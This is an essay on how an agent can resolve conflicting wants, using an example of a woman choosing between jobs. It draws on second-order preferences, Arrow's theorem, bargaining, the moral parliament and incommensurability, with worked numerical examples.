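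Unlike a passing wish, a policy like this makes Mara's choices this month fit with next month's and stops her from reconsidering the city job whenever a rent bill arrives. Because it connects her decisions at different times, Bratman can say that it represents her standpoint in a way that one more desire would not. It can also be more precise than Frankfurt's second-order volitions, since Mara can decide how much a concern should count as well as whether it should move her.

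This is a good answer to Watson's question about what makes one of an agent's attitudes more her own than another. But Mara hasn't yet adopted a policy about her parent and her research, and Bratman's theory doesn't determine which one she should adopt. A policy can also give a life a great deal of unity and still organise it badly, as might happen to someone who resolved at twenty never to disappoint her relatives and kept to that for forty years.

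### Adjusting principles and cases together

Reflective equilibrium gives neither level automatic priority. Nelson Goodman described something like it in logic, where people give up a rule if it allows an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend. John Rawls gave the method its name and applied it to principles of justice. Mara can apply it by treating her second-order preferences as the principles and her judgments about particular choices as the cases.

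She begins with the principle that money should never affect where she works. This fits her conviction that she would refuse the city job even at double the salary. But she also thinks she would have to turn down the laboratory job if it didn't pay enough to cover her parent's care, and she admires a friend who took a dull job to fund his brother's treatment. She could decide she is wrong about the friend, but more plausibly she amends the principle so that money counts when someone depends on it. The amended principle also bears on her opinion of an uncle who worked in insurance. She had always looked down on him, but now realises that he was supporting five people.

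Like Smith's search for coherent desires, this method can change what Mara cares about, but she can keep an end that fits with nothing else if she is sure enough of it. The method sets no threshold for how sure she must be, and another person could make the opposite adjustment without error.

It also leaves open how much each concern should count in the end. Suppose again that each concern pulls with a strength of 2 towards her first choice on that concern and 1 towards her second, and that vocation counts 1.5 times as much as family. The laboratory scores 2 from family and 1.5 from vocation, a total of 3.5. The expedition scores 3 from vocation, plus whatever weight she gives to security, which favours it over the laboratory. If security counts 0.4 times as much as family, the expedition scores 3.4 and she stays at home. If security counts 0.6 times as much, it scores 3.6 and she goes overseas.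 Both weights fit her amended principle and all her verdicts about the friend, the uncle and the double salary.

### Conviction and shame

A second-order preference therefore has no authority just because it is second-order. It should win when it expresses something the person values and would still value if he were calm, had accurate beliefs and nobody was watching. John may want to lose his craving because he hopes to see his children grow up. He would still accept that reason against smoking if nobody else knew he smoked. But he may have picked up the wish from colleagues who sneer at smokers. If he would happily smoke alone on an island, he just wants them to stop sneering. Or he may not have the wish at all, and only say he does because he thinks it sounds respectable.

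False beliefs can also produce a second-order preference. Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. He sees no reason to act on them, unlike a celibate who admits he is giving up something good. The man sincerely wants to be rid of his desires, but if there is no devil, his reason for rejecting them disappears. Watson adds that someone with a puritan upbringing may judge sexual pleasure worthwhile and still feel guilty about it. Her guilt, rather than her desire, then conflicts with her values.

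A desire that a person is ashamed of is sometimes the better guide. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in. He takes his failure to obey his conscience as proof that he is wicked. If he had acted on the motive he thought should move him, he would have betrayed his friend.

Asking where a second-order preference came from isn't enough for Huck or Mara, because people learn their best values from others too. A calm moment won't expose every bad influence either. Frankfurt allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, and Watson notes that second-order volitions might govern what the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* do, even though the state conditions them from birth. Watson concedes that his own theory faces the same difficulty. A person can't detect indoctrination by reflecting in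 a calm moment if it has shaped everything she would say then. She might do better to talk to people who grew up with different values, though this won't always work either.

Mara can try the test on her own wish by asking what she has against the city job apart from what anyone would think of her for taking it. If she finds the work dull and would have no use for the extra money, she can rule the job out. If her only objection is that her old classmates despise people who work for money, she should count security again, and she is back in the circle. But even if the wish passes, she still has to choose between the laboratory and the expedition. She doesn't want to be rid of either her devotion to her parent or her love of research, so she has no second-order objection that could settle that choice.

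## Can competing wants be combined by voting, weighing or bargaining?

Mara doesn't want to give up either her devotion to her parent or her love of research, so she has to let both count. She could treat her three concerns as voters and look for a rule that combines their rankings into one. Majority voting on one pair of jobs at a time produces a cycle instead of a ranking, but other voting rules don't compare options in pairs.

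Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each option points for its place in each ranking. With three jobs, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none. The laboratory (A), the expedition (B) and the city job (C) each come first on one of Mara's concerns and second on another, so each gets 3 points and the three tie instead of forming a circle.

An offer that she would never accept can break the tie. Suppose she hears about D, a second overseas post that is worse than B on all three concerns. D ranks last for family and third for vocation and security. With four jobs, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0, so B gets 6, A and C get 5 each, and D gets 2. B moves ahead only because it beats D on all three concerns, while A and C each beat D on two.

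### Arrow's theorem inside one person

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every voting rule based on rankings has some fault of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that he thought a good rule should meet. Here they are, applied to Mara's concerns, each with a rule that breaks it.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
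|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings her concerns give | Majority voting, used only where it produces no circle |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle | Majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | If every concern favours X over Y, so does the result | Ranking the jobs alphabetically |
| Non-dictatorship | No single concern always gets its way | Putting family first and using the others to break ties |
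| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the result ranks X against Y depends only on how each concern ranks X against Y | The Borda count |

Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. Part of the proof shows that if one concern settles the ranking of one pair of options, it settles the others too. Suppose a rule ranks A above B whenever A is better for family, even if B is better for both vocation and security. Suppose also that the jobs rank A, B, C for family, and that B is better than both A and C for the other two concerns. The rule must put A above B, by assumption, and B above C, because B is better than C for all three concerns. So it must put A above C. But we haven't said how A and C compare for vocation and security, so the ranking for family alone settles that pair too. Similar steps extend this to every pair. The rest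 of the proof shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions must let some concern settle at least one pair in this way.

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this matters for one person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for deriving a person's total preferences from her partial ones meets four plausible conditions and always yields a complete and transitive ranking. Mara could therefore have consistent preferences about family, about vocation and about security, and still have no acceptable way to combine them into a consistent overall ranking. That would undermine the common assumption, described by Kavka (1991) in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, that individual choice raises far fewer theoretical problems than collective choice because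 a rational individual's choices reveal a single scale of value.

Susan Hurley objected in 1985 that Arrow's conditions don't suit a single person's values. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, reports her argument, which is based on the idea that value judgments depend on the other features of the things judged. Voters might rank the same three candidates in any order, so a voting rule has to work for every order. But when Mara considers only her vocation, she ranks the expedition first because of what the work is like. If the work stays the same, she can't rank it last on that basis. To get a different set of rankings we would have to change the jobs, but the theorem requires the options to stay the same.

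Hurley's objection has some force against Arrow's theorem. One could reply that Mara needs a procedure for any three jobs she might be offered, and that A, B and C are only labels, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this isn't the standard reading of Arrow's framework and would make nonsense of some later results. The objection still doesn't help Mara, because her actual rankings already produce a circle under majority voting and a tie under the Borda count.

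Quite ordinary criteria can produce such a circle. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, traces this debate in two other fields where the "voters" are criteria: the choice between scientific theories and the choice between engineering designs. Two engineers, Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson, argued that engineering criteria usually have a single ideal value, with designs getting steadily worse the further they are from it. If the options can be placed along one line so that this holds for every criterion, majority voting never produces a circle. Gaertner answers with an example of four designs of increasing power. The lightest is the least powerful, the cheapest is the most powerful, and one in between has the best ratio of power to weight. With one of the four left out, the three criteria rank the rest in the same pattern as Mara's concerns.

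Marcel Weber suggested dropping a different condition, the ban on dictators, and letting one scientific virtue, fruitfulness, overrule the rest. A dictator among voters is unfair to the others, but Mara would wrong nobody by always putting her family first. That policy would be extreme, though, because she would have to give up the most important research of her life for one more family visit a year.

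She could also give up the independence condition, as *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2017) recommends for a related problem about comparing different people's well-being. This has some merit, because if ten jobs fall between the expedition and the laboratory in one concern's ranking, that is some evidence that the expedition does much better on that concern. But the number of jobs in between depends on which jobs are on offer, and D showed how misleading it can be.

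Letting a concern remain neutral about some pairs doesn't help much either. Suppose that, of four jobs, family favours W over X and Y over Z, vocation favours X over Y and Z over W, and neither has a view about the other pairs. If a concern prevails wherever the other has no view, W ranks above X, X above Y, Y above Z and Z above W, even though the two concerns never disagree. Binder shows that no such circle can arise if, whenever one concern favours A over B and one favours B over C, some concern favours A over C. A version of Sen and Williams's rule, on which one option ranks above another if some concern favours it and none opposes it, is then transitive, but it still leaves Mara's three jobs unranked.

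### How strong is each preference?

All these rules ignore how much better one job is than another. Arrow left this information out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. But Mara's concerns are all her own, and she has presumably traded them off before, for example by giving up overtime to visit her parent. So suppose she scores each job from 0 to 10 on each concern.

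| Job | Family | Vocation | Security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (local laboratory) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| B (overseas research) | 0 | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| C (city job) | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

The scores match her three rankings but produce no circle or tie. The laboratory and the expedition score almost the same on vocation, and the expedition and the city score almost the same on security. If she gives her concerns equal weight, the expedition wins.

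The scores need to measure how strongly Mara prefers one option to another. The usual way to measure this, which goes back to F. P. Ramsey, uses gambles. Thinking only of her vocation, Mara might be indifferent between the laboratory for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the expedition and a 10% chance of the city job. If the expedition scores 10 and the city job 0, the laboratory then scores 9. This lets us compare differences within one concern, but the numbers at the two ends are arbitrary. A vocational scale from 0 to 20 would describe her preferences equally well.

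Adding the scores also assumes that each concern contributes independently of the others, which may be false here. If Mara goes overseas or to the city, she may have to pay someone to look after her parent, whereas if she stays she can do much of the caring herself. The value of a salary to her then depends on how she arranges that care, so she can't capture it in a single column. She could fix the table by scoring the money she would have left after paying for care, but she would have to check for every such connection.

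### Making the scales comparable

Mara's total for the expedition is only half a point higher than her total for the laboratory. The laboratory leads by 10 points on family, while the expedition leads by 10.5 on vocation and security together. The laboratory would win if a point of family counted just over 5% more than a point of vocation or security, but she can't work out from the three separate scales whether it should.

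This problem has received most attention in work on moral uncertainty, which asks what someone should do if she isn't sure which moral theory is true. One proposal is to multiply each theory's score for an action by the probability that the theory is correct, and choose the action with the highest total. Newberry and Ord (2021) explain in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that there is no accepted way to compare the scores of different theories. Some philosophers therefore rescale the scores to give each theory equal influence before applying the probabilities. The simplest method gives every theory the same best and worst score. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compared several methods in 2020 and concluded that the most promising was to equalise the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average.

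Mara's scales all run from a worst score of 0 to a best score of 10, but their variances differ. On family, the city job falls halfway between the other two, while on vocation and security all three jobs are at or near the ends of the scale. Scores near the extremes separate the totals more, so an equal range doesn't give each concern equal influence. To correct for this, we can divide each score by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of its column.

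| Job | Family (÷ 4.08) | Vocation (÷ 4.50) | Security (÷ 4.60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (local laboratory) | 2.45 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.45 |
| B (overseas research) | 0 | 2.22 | 2.06 | 4.29 |
| C (city job) | 1.22 | 0 | 2.17 | 3.40 |

A point of family now counts about 10% more than a point of vocation and 13% more than a point of security, so the laboratory wins. Mara has changed only what counts as an equal say, and has learned nothing new about the jobs or how much she cares for her parent.

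Equalising the variance also makes the result depend on options Mara would never take. If D scores 0 for family (only slightly worse than B), 5 for vocation and 5 for security, the spreads change and the expedition wins again, by 4.89 to 4.70. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that rescaling can conflict with standard principles of decision theory, one of which is that such options should not change how the others are ranked. Mara could fix the scales once, using all the jobs she might reasonably have been offered, but then she would have to decide which jobs those are.

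It also isn't obvious that wants should have equal weight. Each moral theory is meant to cover everything that matters morally, so if we can't compare their scores, treating them alike is a reasonable default. Wants aren't meant to be comprehensive in this way. Mara might also like an office with a window, and some jobs would satisfy that want better than others. If we stretched its scores until they spread the jobs as widely as her concern for her parent does, it would count just as much, even though its original spread was small because the window matters little to her.

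### Bargaining and the fallback

A bargain can avoid comparing the scales. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome with the highest product of gains. Each party's gain is its score for the outcome minus its score for the fallback, which is what happens if they don't agree. For Mara we would multiply three gains, one for each concern. If we doubled every score on the vocational scale, including the fallback, every product would double and their order would stay the same. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies bargaining theory to the choice between moral theories.

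Suppose that if Mara reaches no bargain, all the offers lapse, which scores 0 on every concern. Each of her three jobs also scores 0 on one concern, so the product of its scores is 0, and bargaining ranks the three equally. Now suppose two more offers arrive. E is a research post two hours from her parent, with decent pay and a field trip each summer. F is closer to home and has better research, but pays badly.

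| Offer | Family | Vocation | Security | Total | Product, fallback 0, 0, 0 | Product, fallback 4, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 | 2 × 6 × 6 = 72 |
| F | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | 8 × 7 × 3 = 168 | 4 × 7 × 3 = 84 |

Both have lower totals than the laboratory or the expedition, so a simple sum would reject them. Multiplying the scores favours balanced options, so E wins. In the last column, if Mara turned everything down she would stay in her present job, close enough to her parent to score 4 for family. Failing to reach a bargain would then be less bad for family, which strengthens its bargaining position, so F wins.

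A fallback makes sense in bargaining between people, because a seller who has another buyer can walk away. Mara's concern for her family has no such alternative, and it isn't clear what it would mean for her concerns to fail to agree. Perhaps she would stay where she is, or act on whichever concern was strongest that evening. The choice of fallback can decide the outcome, so bargaining replaces one arbitrary choice with another.

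Nash also allowed bargainers to agree on a lottery. With the fallback at zero, tossing a fair coin between the laboratory and the expedition gives average scores of 5, 9.5 and 4.75, and a product of about 226, slightly higher than E's. But whichever way the coin lands, Mara gets a job that gives either her family or her security nothing, so she doesn't get the balance that was the reason for choosing the lottery.

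### A parliament of wants

The moral parliament combines bargaining with voting. Bostrom (2009) described it as a metaphor for handling moral uncertainty and didn't think it exactly correct, and Newberry and Ord develop it further. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the probability that the theory is true. The delegates propose compromises and trade votes. Each then votes for one option, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that an option with 20% of the votes has a 20% chance. In fact the option with the most votes wins. The pretence gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups, without the risk that an option hardly anyone wanted will be chosen.

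Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to a theory that counts only human welfare, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against ever eating pork. If she followed her most probable theory, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. The curry is few delegates' first choice, but nobody strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on it, though they don't calculate this.

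They argue that a parliament finds compromises that weighted sums miss. Suppose one option is excellent by one theory and barely tolerable by another, and a second option is the reverse. A weighted sum will usually choose one of these over a third option that is fairly good by both. Similarly, a weighted sum would choose Mara's E over A, B and C only for a narrow range of weights, such as 40% for family, 21% for vocation and 39% for security.

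A parliament might not choose E either. Suppose each of Mara's concerns gets a third of the delegates, and they have only the choice of job to decide. If each group votes for its favourite, the supposed lottery offers family an average score of 5, vocation 6.33 and security 6.5. E scores 6 for each concern, so the delegates for vocation and security would refuse it. Nor can any two groups both gain by agreeing to support one of the original jobs. Each group therefore votes for its favourite, and the real count is another three-way tie.

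The delegates may be able to break the tie if they have other decisions to make. Security's delegates lose only half a point by switching from the city job to the expedition, while vocation's delegates gain 10. If Mara also has to decide how much of her pay to save, vocation's delegates could promise their votes on savings in return for the votes of security's delegates on the job. She would then go overseas and save a lot of her pay. Such trades let delegates use their influence where they have most at stake, but they also make the choice of job depend on what else is on the agenda. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament that takes decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series. They say that taking every decision of a lifetime together would avoid this but be useless in practice. They also admit that their parliament can produce circles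 when it compares options in pairs, just as Mara's majorities do.

### Nobody to be fair to

The parliament was meant for someone who is unsure which theory is right, and the probability she gives each theory sets its number of delegates. Mara is sure that her parent, her research and her security all matter, so she has no such probabilities to use when the delegates represent her wants instead. Some of the reasons for compromise also no longer apply.

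In a real parliament, a majority that always wins treats the minority unfairly, because the people in the minority have lives that go badly. If Mara takes the laboratory job and her security scores 0, she may be poor, but her wish for money hasn't been treated unfairly, because wants are not agents and have no interests of their own. So we can't recommend E because it is fair to all three concerns. We can recommend it only if Mara herself would rather do tolerably well on each than very well on two and badly on the third. Many people would, but someone who would gladly be poor for the sake of great research makes no mistake, and a rule that always favours balance would misrepresent her preferences.

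Bargaining can stop one intense want from deciding everything, an advantage that doesn't depend on fairness. A craving can feel many times stronger than anything else a person wants, so it would dominate a simple sum. Newberry and Ord object that moral theories on which the stakes are enormous would dominate in the same way. In a parliament, a theory gets no extra delegates for assigning higher stakes. Mara could likewise cap the influence of a want whose felt strength she distrusts.

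Imagining her concerns negotiating may also help her think, because it makes her more likely to ask the laboratory about summer fieldwork and so discover that E exists. This is useful even if no rule for counting delegates has any authority.

### Dividing a concern in two

Whoever draws up the list of concerns can also affect the result. Mara might notice that her concern for family is really two concerns, being with her parent and staying close to her brother, both of which rank the jobs A, C, B. If she gives each a vote, the Borda count is no longer tied, and A wins with 5 points to C's 4 and B's 3. But she could equally split vocation into discovery and reputation, which would make B win with 5, or security into salary and pension, which would make C win. Gaertner suggests deliberately counting an important criterion more than once, or adding another closely related to it. This is a convenient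 way to apply a weight Mara has already chosen, but she could also apply one by accident when she lists her concerns.

Newberry and Ord answer this for moral theories by giving each theory delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it. If someone is 90% confident in utilitarianism, it gets 90 of 100 delegates, whether they all represent one version or are split evenly among ten. Mara could likewise divide family's delegates between her parent and her brother, but she must first know how many delegates family should have.

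She still needs a way to set the weights. She could use how strongly she feels each concern, but that changes with a hospital visit or a rent bill. Her past choices are a steadier guide, but they may reflect habits she now regrets, and she has probably never faced a choice like this one. She could also ask herself how much satisfaction in her work she would give up to be near her parent, but that is close to the question the weights were supposed to answer.

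Robert Nozick thought it was a mistake to look for weights that exist before the decision. He wrote that the process of deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If he is right, Mara's weights can't explain why she ought to choose the laboratory, because she partly sets them by choosing it. They can still commit her to her decision. Someone who turned down the expedition for her parent's sake, and then missed every visit for a conference, would have to explain what had changed.

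### Idealising before or after combining

Mara could improve her concerns before or after she combines them. Economists and philosophers who combine different people's preferences often clean them up first. *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, for example, discusses a view on which the moral ranking of outcomes must respect people's "laundered" preferences. Cleaning up first is clearly best when a preference rests on a false belief. If the expedition is actually desk work, its score of 10 for vocation is wrong, and so is any total that includes it.

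The case is less clear when reflection changes the strength of a concern. Suppose Mara comes to see that half of her concern for her family is guilt that she doesn't endorse, so every score in that column should count for half. If she halves the scores before equalising the variance, the correction has no effect, because their standard deviation also halves and dividing one by the other gives the same figures as before. The laboratory still wins by 4.45 to 4.29. If she equalises the variance first and then halves family's contribution, the laboratory falls to 3.23 and the expedition wins.

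The second order seems right in this case, because the first discards what Mara has learned through reflection about how much her family should count. Giving concerns an equal say is at best a starting point for someone who knows nothing about their proper weights, so she shouldn't rescale hers as if she had learned nothing.

Combining concerns is more complicated if idealisation produces several versions of Mara, as in the proposals to let them vote or trade. Each version could combine her own three concerns, and the versions could then vote on the jobs. Or they could first agree on a single ranking for each concern and then combine those rankings. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List studies groups whose members each have several rankings, and proves a theorem like Arrow's for them. Besides the danger that one member will dictate to the rest,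 he finds a danger that one dimension will dominate the others. For Mara, that would mean that a single concern decided which job she ranked first, however many idealised selves she consulted.

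## Can an agent choose well without ranking the options?

Every rule for combining Mara's concerns requires something she may not have, such as a set of weights or a fallback. She may therefore have to choose between the local laboratory (A) and overseas research (B) without ranking them. How she should choose depends partly on why she can't rank them. If she has a preference she hasn't noticed, she should keep looking for it, but if she has none, looking wastes time.

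### The small-improvement argument

After weeks of thought, Mara judges neither job better than the other. The laboratory then offers another $500 a year. The new offer (A+) is plainly better than the old one, yet she still doesn't think it better than the expedition. As with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, this suggests that the laboratory's original offer and the expedition weren't equally good.

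Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because if A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz gave a version about value, in which someone chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

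Mara's weeks of hesitation may not establish the first and third premises. Her hesitation shows that she can't tell whether A+ is better than B, but the argument requires that A+ isn't better. Chang, who named the argument, accepts that the argument alone doesn't establish that the options are incomparable.

### Why can't she rank the jobs?

In *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 essay collection, Andersson and Herlitz call two options incommensurable if neither is determinately better than the other and they aren't determinately equal. Philosophers explain such cases in at least four ways.

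Perhaps one job is better by Mara's own standards and she doesn't know which. A raise of $500 wouldn't help her decide then, because she still wouldn't know which job was better. This explanation is plausible if she has overlooked how much her parent matters to her, but harder to believe once she has gone over every fact and feeling. If her own attitudes determine which job is better for her, they would have to settle the comparison to within $500 a year, even though nothing she thinks, feels or does reveals the answer.

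Raz thinks the options in such cases are incomparable, and that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz explains this by saying that people who would make the trade aren't capable of that kind of companionship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Mara may feel similarly about time with her parent. But she has given up overtime for a visit and presumably wouldn't have given up a year's salary for one, so she does make some comparisons between that time and money.

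Chang thinks the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In Mara's case, her argument starts by repeatedly making the expedition slightly worse in one respect, until it is clearly worse than the laboratory job and therefore comparable with it. Chang holds that when options are so different, a small change in one respect can't make incomparable options comparable, so the original expedition must have been comparable too. The philosopher Luke Elson has examined the argument's resemblance to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does.

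The philosopher John Broome attributes the same cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Similarly, there may be many acceptable precise weightings of family against vocation for Mara. A is better on some of them and B on others, and $500 isn't enough to make one job better on all of them. In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome points out that vagueness comes in degrees. As the expedition improves, it becomes better on more of the acceptable weightings, until it is better on all of them. He thinks this gradual change is harder to explain if it is definitely true that neither job is better and that they aren't equal.

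Chang objects that people can settle a vague question by stipulation but can't settle a hard choice that way. If we decide to call a borderline man bald, that settles the question, but if Mara simply declares the laboratory better, she will still wonder whether it is. Some defenders of vagueness reply that she wonders only because so much is at stake. Chang answers that stipulation also fails when nothing is at stake. A teacher comparing two very different finger paintings can't settle which is more beautiful by declaring one the winner.

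This is a good objection if the vagueness lies only in the word "better". It is weaker if the vagueness lies in how much Mara cares about her family, since she can't change that by redefining a word. Each of the four explanations may also be right for different people. A month of reflection might reveal a preference Mara had missed, while someone else might still have no preference after ten years.

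### Two rules for choosing

Mara can still use maximality, Sen's rule that let Buridan's ass eat from either haystack. It permits any option unless an alternative is better. It rules out the plain laboratory offer if A+ is available, but permits both A+ and B. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stricter rule in *Hard Choices* (1986). It permits an option only if it is best on at least one acceptable weighting of the agent's values.

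Suppose Mara cares only about family and vocation, and any division of weight between them is acceptable. One job scores 10 for family and 0 for vocation, a second scores 0 for family and 10 for vocation, and a third, a compromise between them, scores 4 on each.

| Weight on family | Family job (10, 0) | Research job (0, 10) | Compromise (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 70% | 7 | 3 | 4 |
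| 50% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 30% | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The compromise beats the family job if family gets less than 40% of the weight, and it beats the research job if family gets more than 60%. So neither job is better than the compromise on every weighting, and maximality permits choosing the compromise. But the compromise never beats both jobs on the same weighting, so it is never best and Levi's rule forbids it.

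The case for ruling out the compromise is that Mara can tell she could do better without knowing her weights. Being unsure of them doesn't make the compromise a better choice either. If she thinks it equally likely that only family matters and that only vocation does, each of the other jobs has an expected score of 5. A coin toss between them would also average 5 on each concern, which is more than the compromise gives on either.

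However, the coin would leave one of Mara's concerns with nothing, as would the lottery in Nash's bargain. If she minds that, a weighted sum misdescribes what she cares about. She could instead multiply the scores, for example, which gives the compromise 16 and the other two jobs 0. If she allowed that method as well as weighted sums, the compromise would be best on at least one acceptable evaluation, and she could choose it in the spirit of Levi's rule. So before she uses the rule to reject a compromise, she has to ask whether she values balance for its own sake.

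Small differences in score can also change what Levi's rule allows. Offer E, the research post two hours from Mara's parent, scored 6 on all three of her concerns and was best for a narrow range of weights. If it had scored 5.8 on each, no weights would have put it ahead of all three original jobs, and the rule would have forbidden it. The rule also depends on the whole list of options. Mara could take the compromise if her only alternative were the research job or the family job, but not if both were available. Defenders can reply that only the full list shows that, whatever the weights, one of the other jobs is better than the compromise.

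In his chapter of the collection, Herlitz combines the two tests. An option passes if no alternative is better and it is best on at least one acceptable way of making the standard precise. This seems right if Mara's weights are unsettled and could be made more precise in several ways. But if her concerns are incomparable, no weighting is a candidate for the correct one, and it is less clear why she should reject an option for not being best under any weighting.

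The two rules can also give different answers about gambles. Suppose two recruiters will rely on the same coin toss. On heads, the first gives Mara A and the second gives her B with $500. On tails, the first gives her B and the second gives her A with $500. However the coin lands, she won't prefer the second recruiter's job with $500 to the first recruiter's job. Yet the second recruiter offers the same chances of the same jobs, plus $500. The philosopher Caspar Hare argues that in such cases one should take the extra money, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little agreement about this. Levi's rule gives the same answer as Hare, because the second recruiter's offer has a higher average score on every weighting that gives money any weight. Maximality doesn't give an answer unless it is combined with a method for comparing gambles.

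### Picking and committing

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his mother, who depended on him, and leaving for England to join the Free French Forces. No advice settled the matter, and Sartre thought the student had to invent his own answer. If neither option is better, both rules will probably permit either, and the student still has to do one or the other.

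The student could simply pick. Raz thinks reasons usually leave a person with several acceptable options, and that choosing one is an ordinary exercise of the will. The student doesn't need a further reason to prefer the option he takes, since he already has a good reason to take it. If he left to fight the occupation, telling his mother so would be a true and sufficient explanation, although he could have given an equally good one for staying.

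Another method is to use a tie-breaker, but this can make an agent's choices circular. Suppose Mara takes whichever job starts sooner when she can't rank two offers on their merits. A starts in May, B in June and A+ in July. She takes A over B and B over A+ because they start sooner, but A+ over A because it pays more. If all three are available, she rejects A as worse than A+ and then takes B, which starts sooner than A+. If the laboratory then withdraws A+, she switches from B to A, although she wasn't going to take A+ anyway. Andersson and Herlitz give a similar example with fruit, and Herlitz argues that such methods need extra constraints to prevent this. Mara could avoid the problem by choosing only once, from the full list, but not if the offers arrive in pairs.

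Chang proposes that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one of them by committing herself to it or to some feature of it. The student might commit himself to caring for his mother, which would then count for more in his life. Chang contrasts this with drifting, in which a person takes an option for the reasons she already has, without committing herself. Drifting is rational too, but Chang thinks a drifter misses the chance to make herself someone for whom that option is right. Chang's idea is close to Carlsmith's view that people partly create their values by choosing, and to Horne's proposal that they choose which idealised self to trust.

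Chang restricts this power to cases that a person's other reasons leave open, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. Elson is doubtful even about those cases. If the student promises his mother he will stay, he changes the facts, because she now has his word. But if he merely wills that her needs count for more, the facts stay the same, and it is unclear how her needs could have become more important.

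Chang supports her view by observing that people often keep deliberating after concluding that neither option is better. This would seem pointless if they were only looking for existing reasons. Elson replies that people also keep deliberating after finding an option that looks best. He went on comparing travel insurance policies after finding the one he eventually bought, because he wanted to be sure he wasn't wasting money. Mara may likewise be lying awake to check for something she has missed. That would explain her continued deliberation without assuming that deliberation creates reasons, although it doesn't show that people can't create them.

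### Can he release himself?

Broome tests these ideas by giving the student a second choice. On the first day he can stay with his mother or leave by a fairly safe route, and he stays. By the next day the safe route has closed, and he can stay or leave by a dangerous one. He leaves. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but he ends up taking the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one. The money pump argument against incomplete preferences relies on the same pattern.

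If Broome is right about vagueness, the student has made a mistake. If staying is at least as good as taking the safe route, then staying is better than taking the dangerous one, and he shouldn't have left on the second day. If the safe route is better than staying, he should have left on the first day. Every way of making "better" precise makes one of his choices wrong, even if there is no fact about which one.

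If the student turned down the better route on the first day, it doesn't follow that he must stay on the second. Elson argued that it does, but Broome answers with a case in which both routes are clearly better than staying. In that case, if the student wrongly stayed on the first day, he should obviously take the dangerous route on the second, because staying again would repeat his mistake. So turning down a better way of leaving isn't always a reason to turn down a worse one.

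Chang thinks the student has not necessarily made a mistake. In her view, hard choices exist partly to let people change direction, and a person can rationally accept some loss to do so. This is plausible if the student changes course once, after coming to see his life differently overnight, but less so if he unpacks and repacks every week while the routes out become more dangerous. Chang agrees that this freedom has a limit. It lasts only while the options are on a par, and she thinks too much loss would undermine a person's rational agency.

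If his first choice was merely an intention to stay, Broome thinks it would be irrational for him to abandon it without thinking, but not to reconsider it and change his mind. In earlier work, Broome also said that someone who changes his mind this way should disown the first choice, because it would be puzzling to endorse both at once.

Chang's kind of commitment is supposed to do more, because it adds a reason that may make staying better than leaving by the dangerous route. But if the student created that reason by willing it, it seems he could cancel it in the same way. His commitment would then last only as long as he wanted it to, and would constrain him hardly more than an intention. If he can't cancel it, he is bound by something he willed yesterday even if he now sees no merit in it. A promise avoids this problem because only his mother can release him from it.

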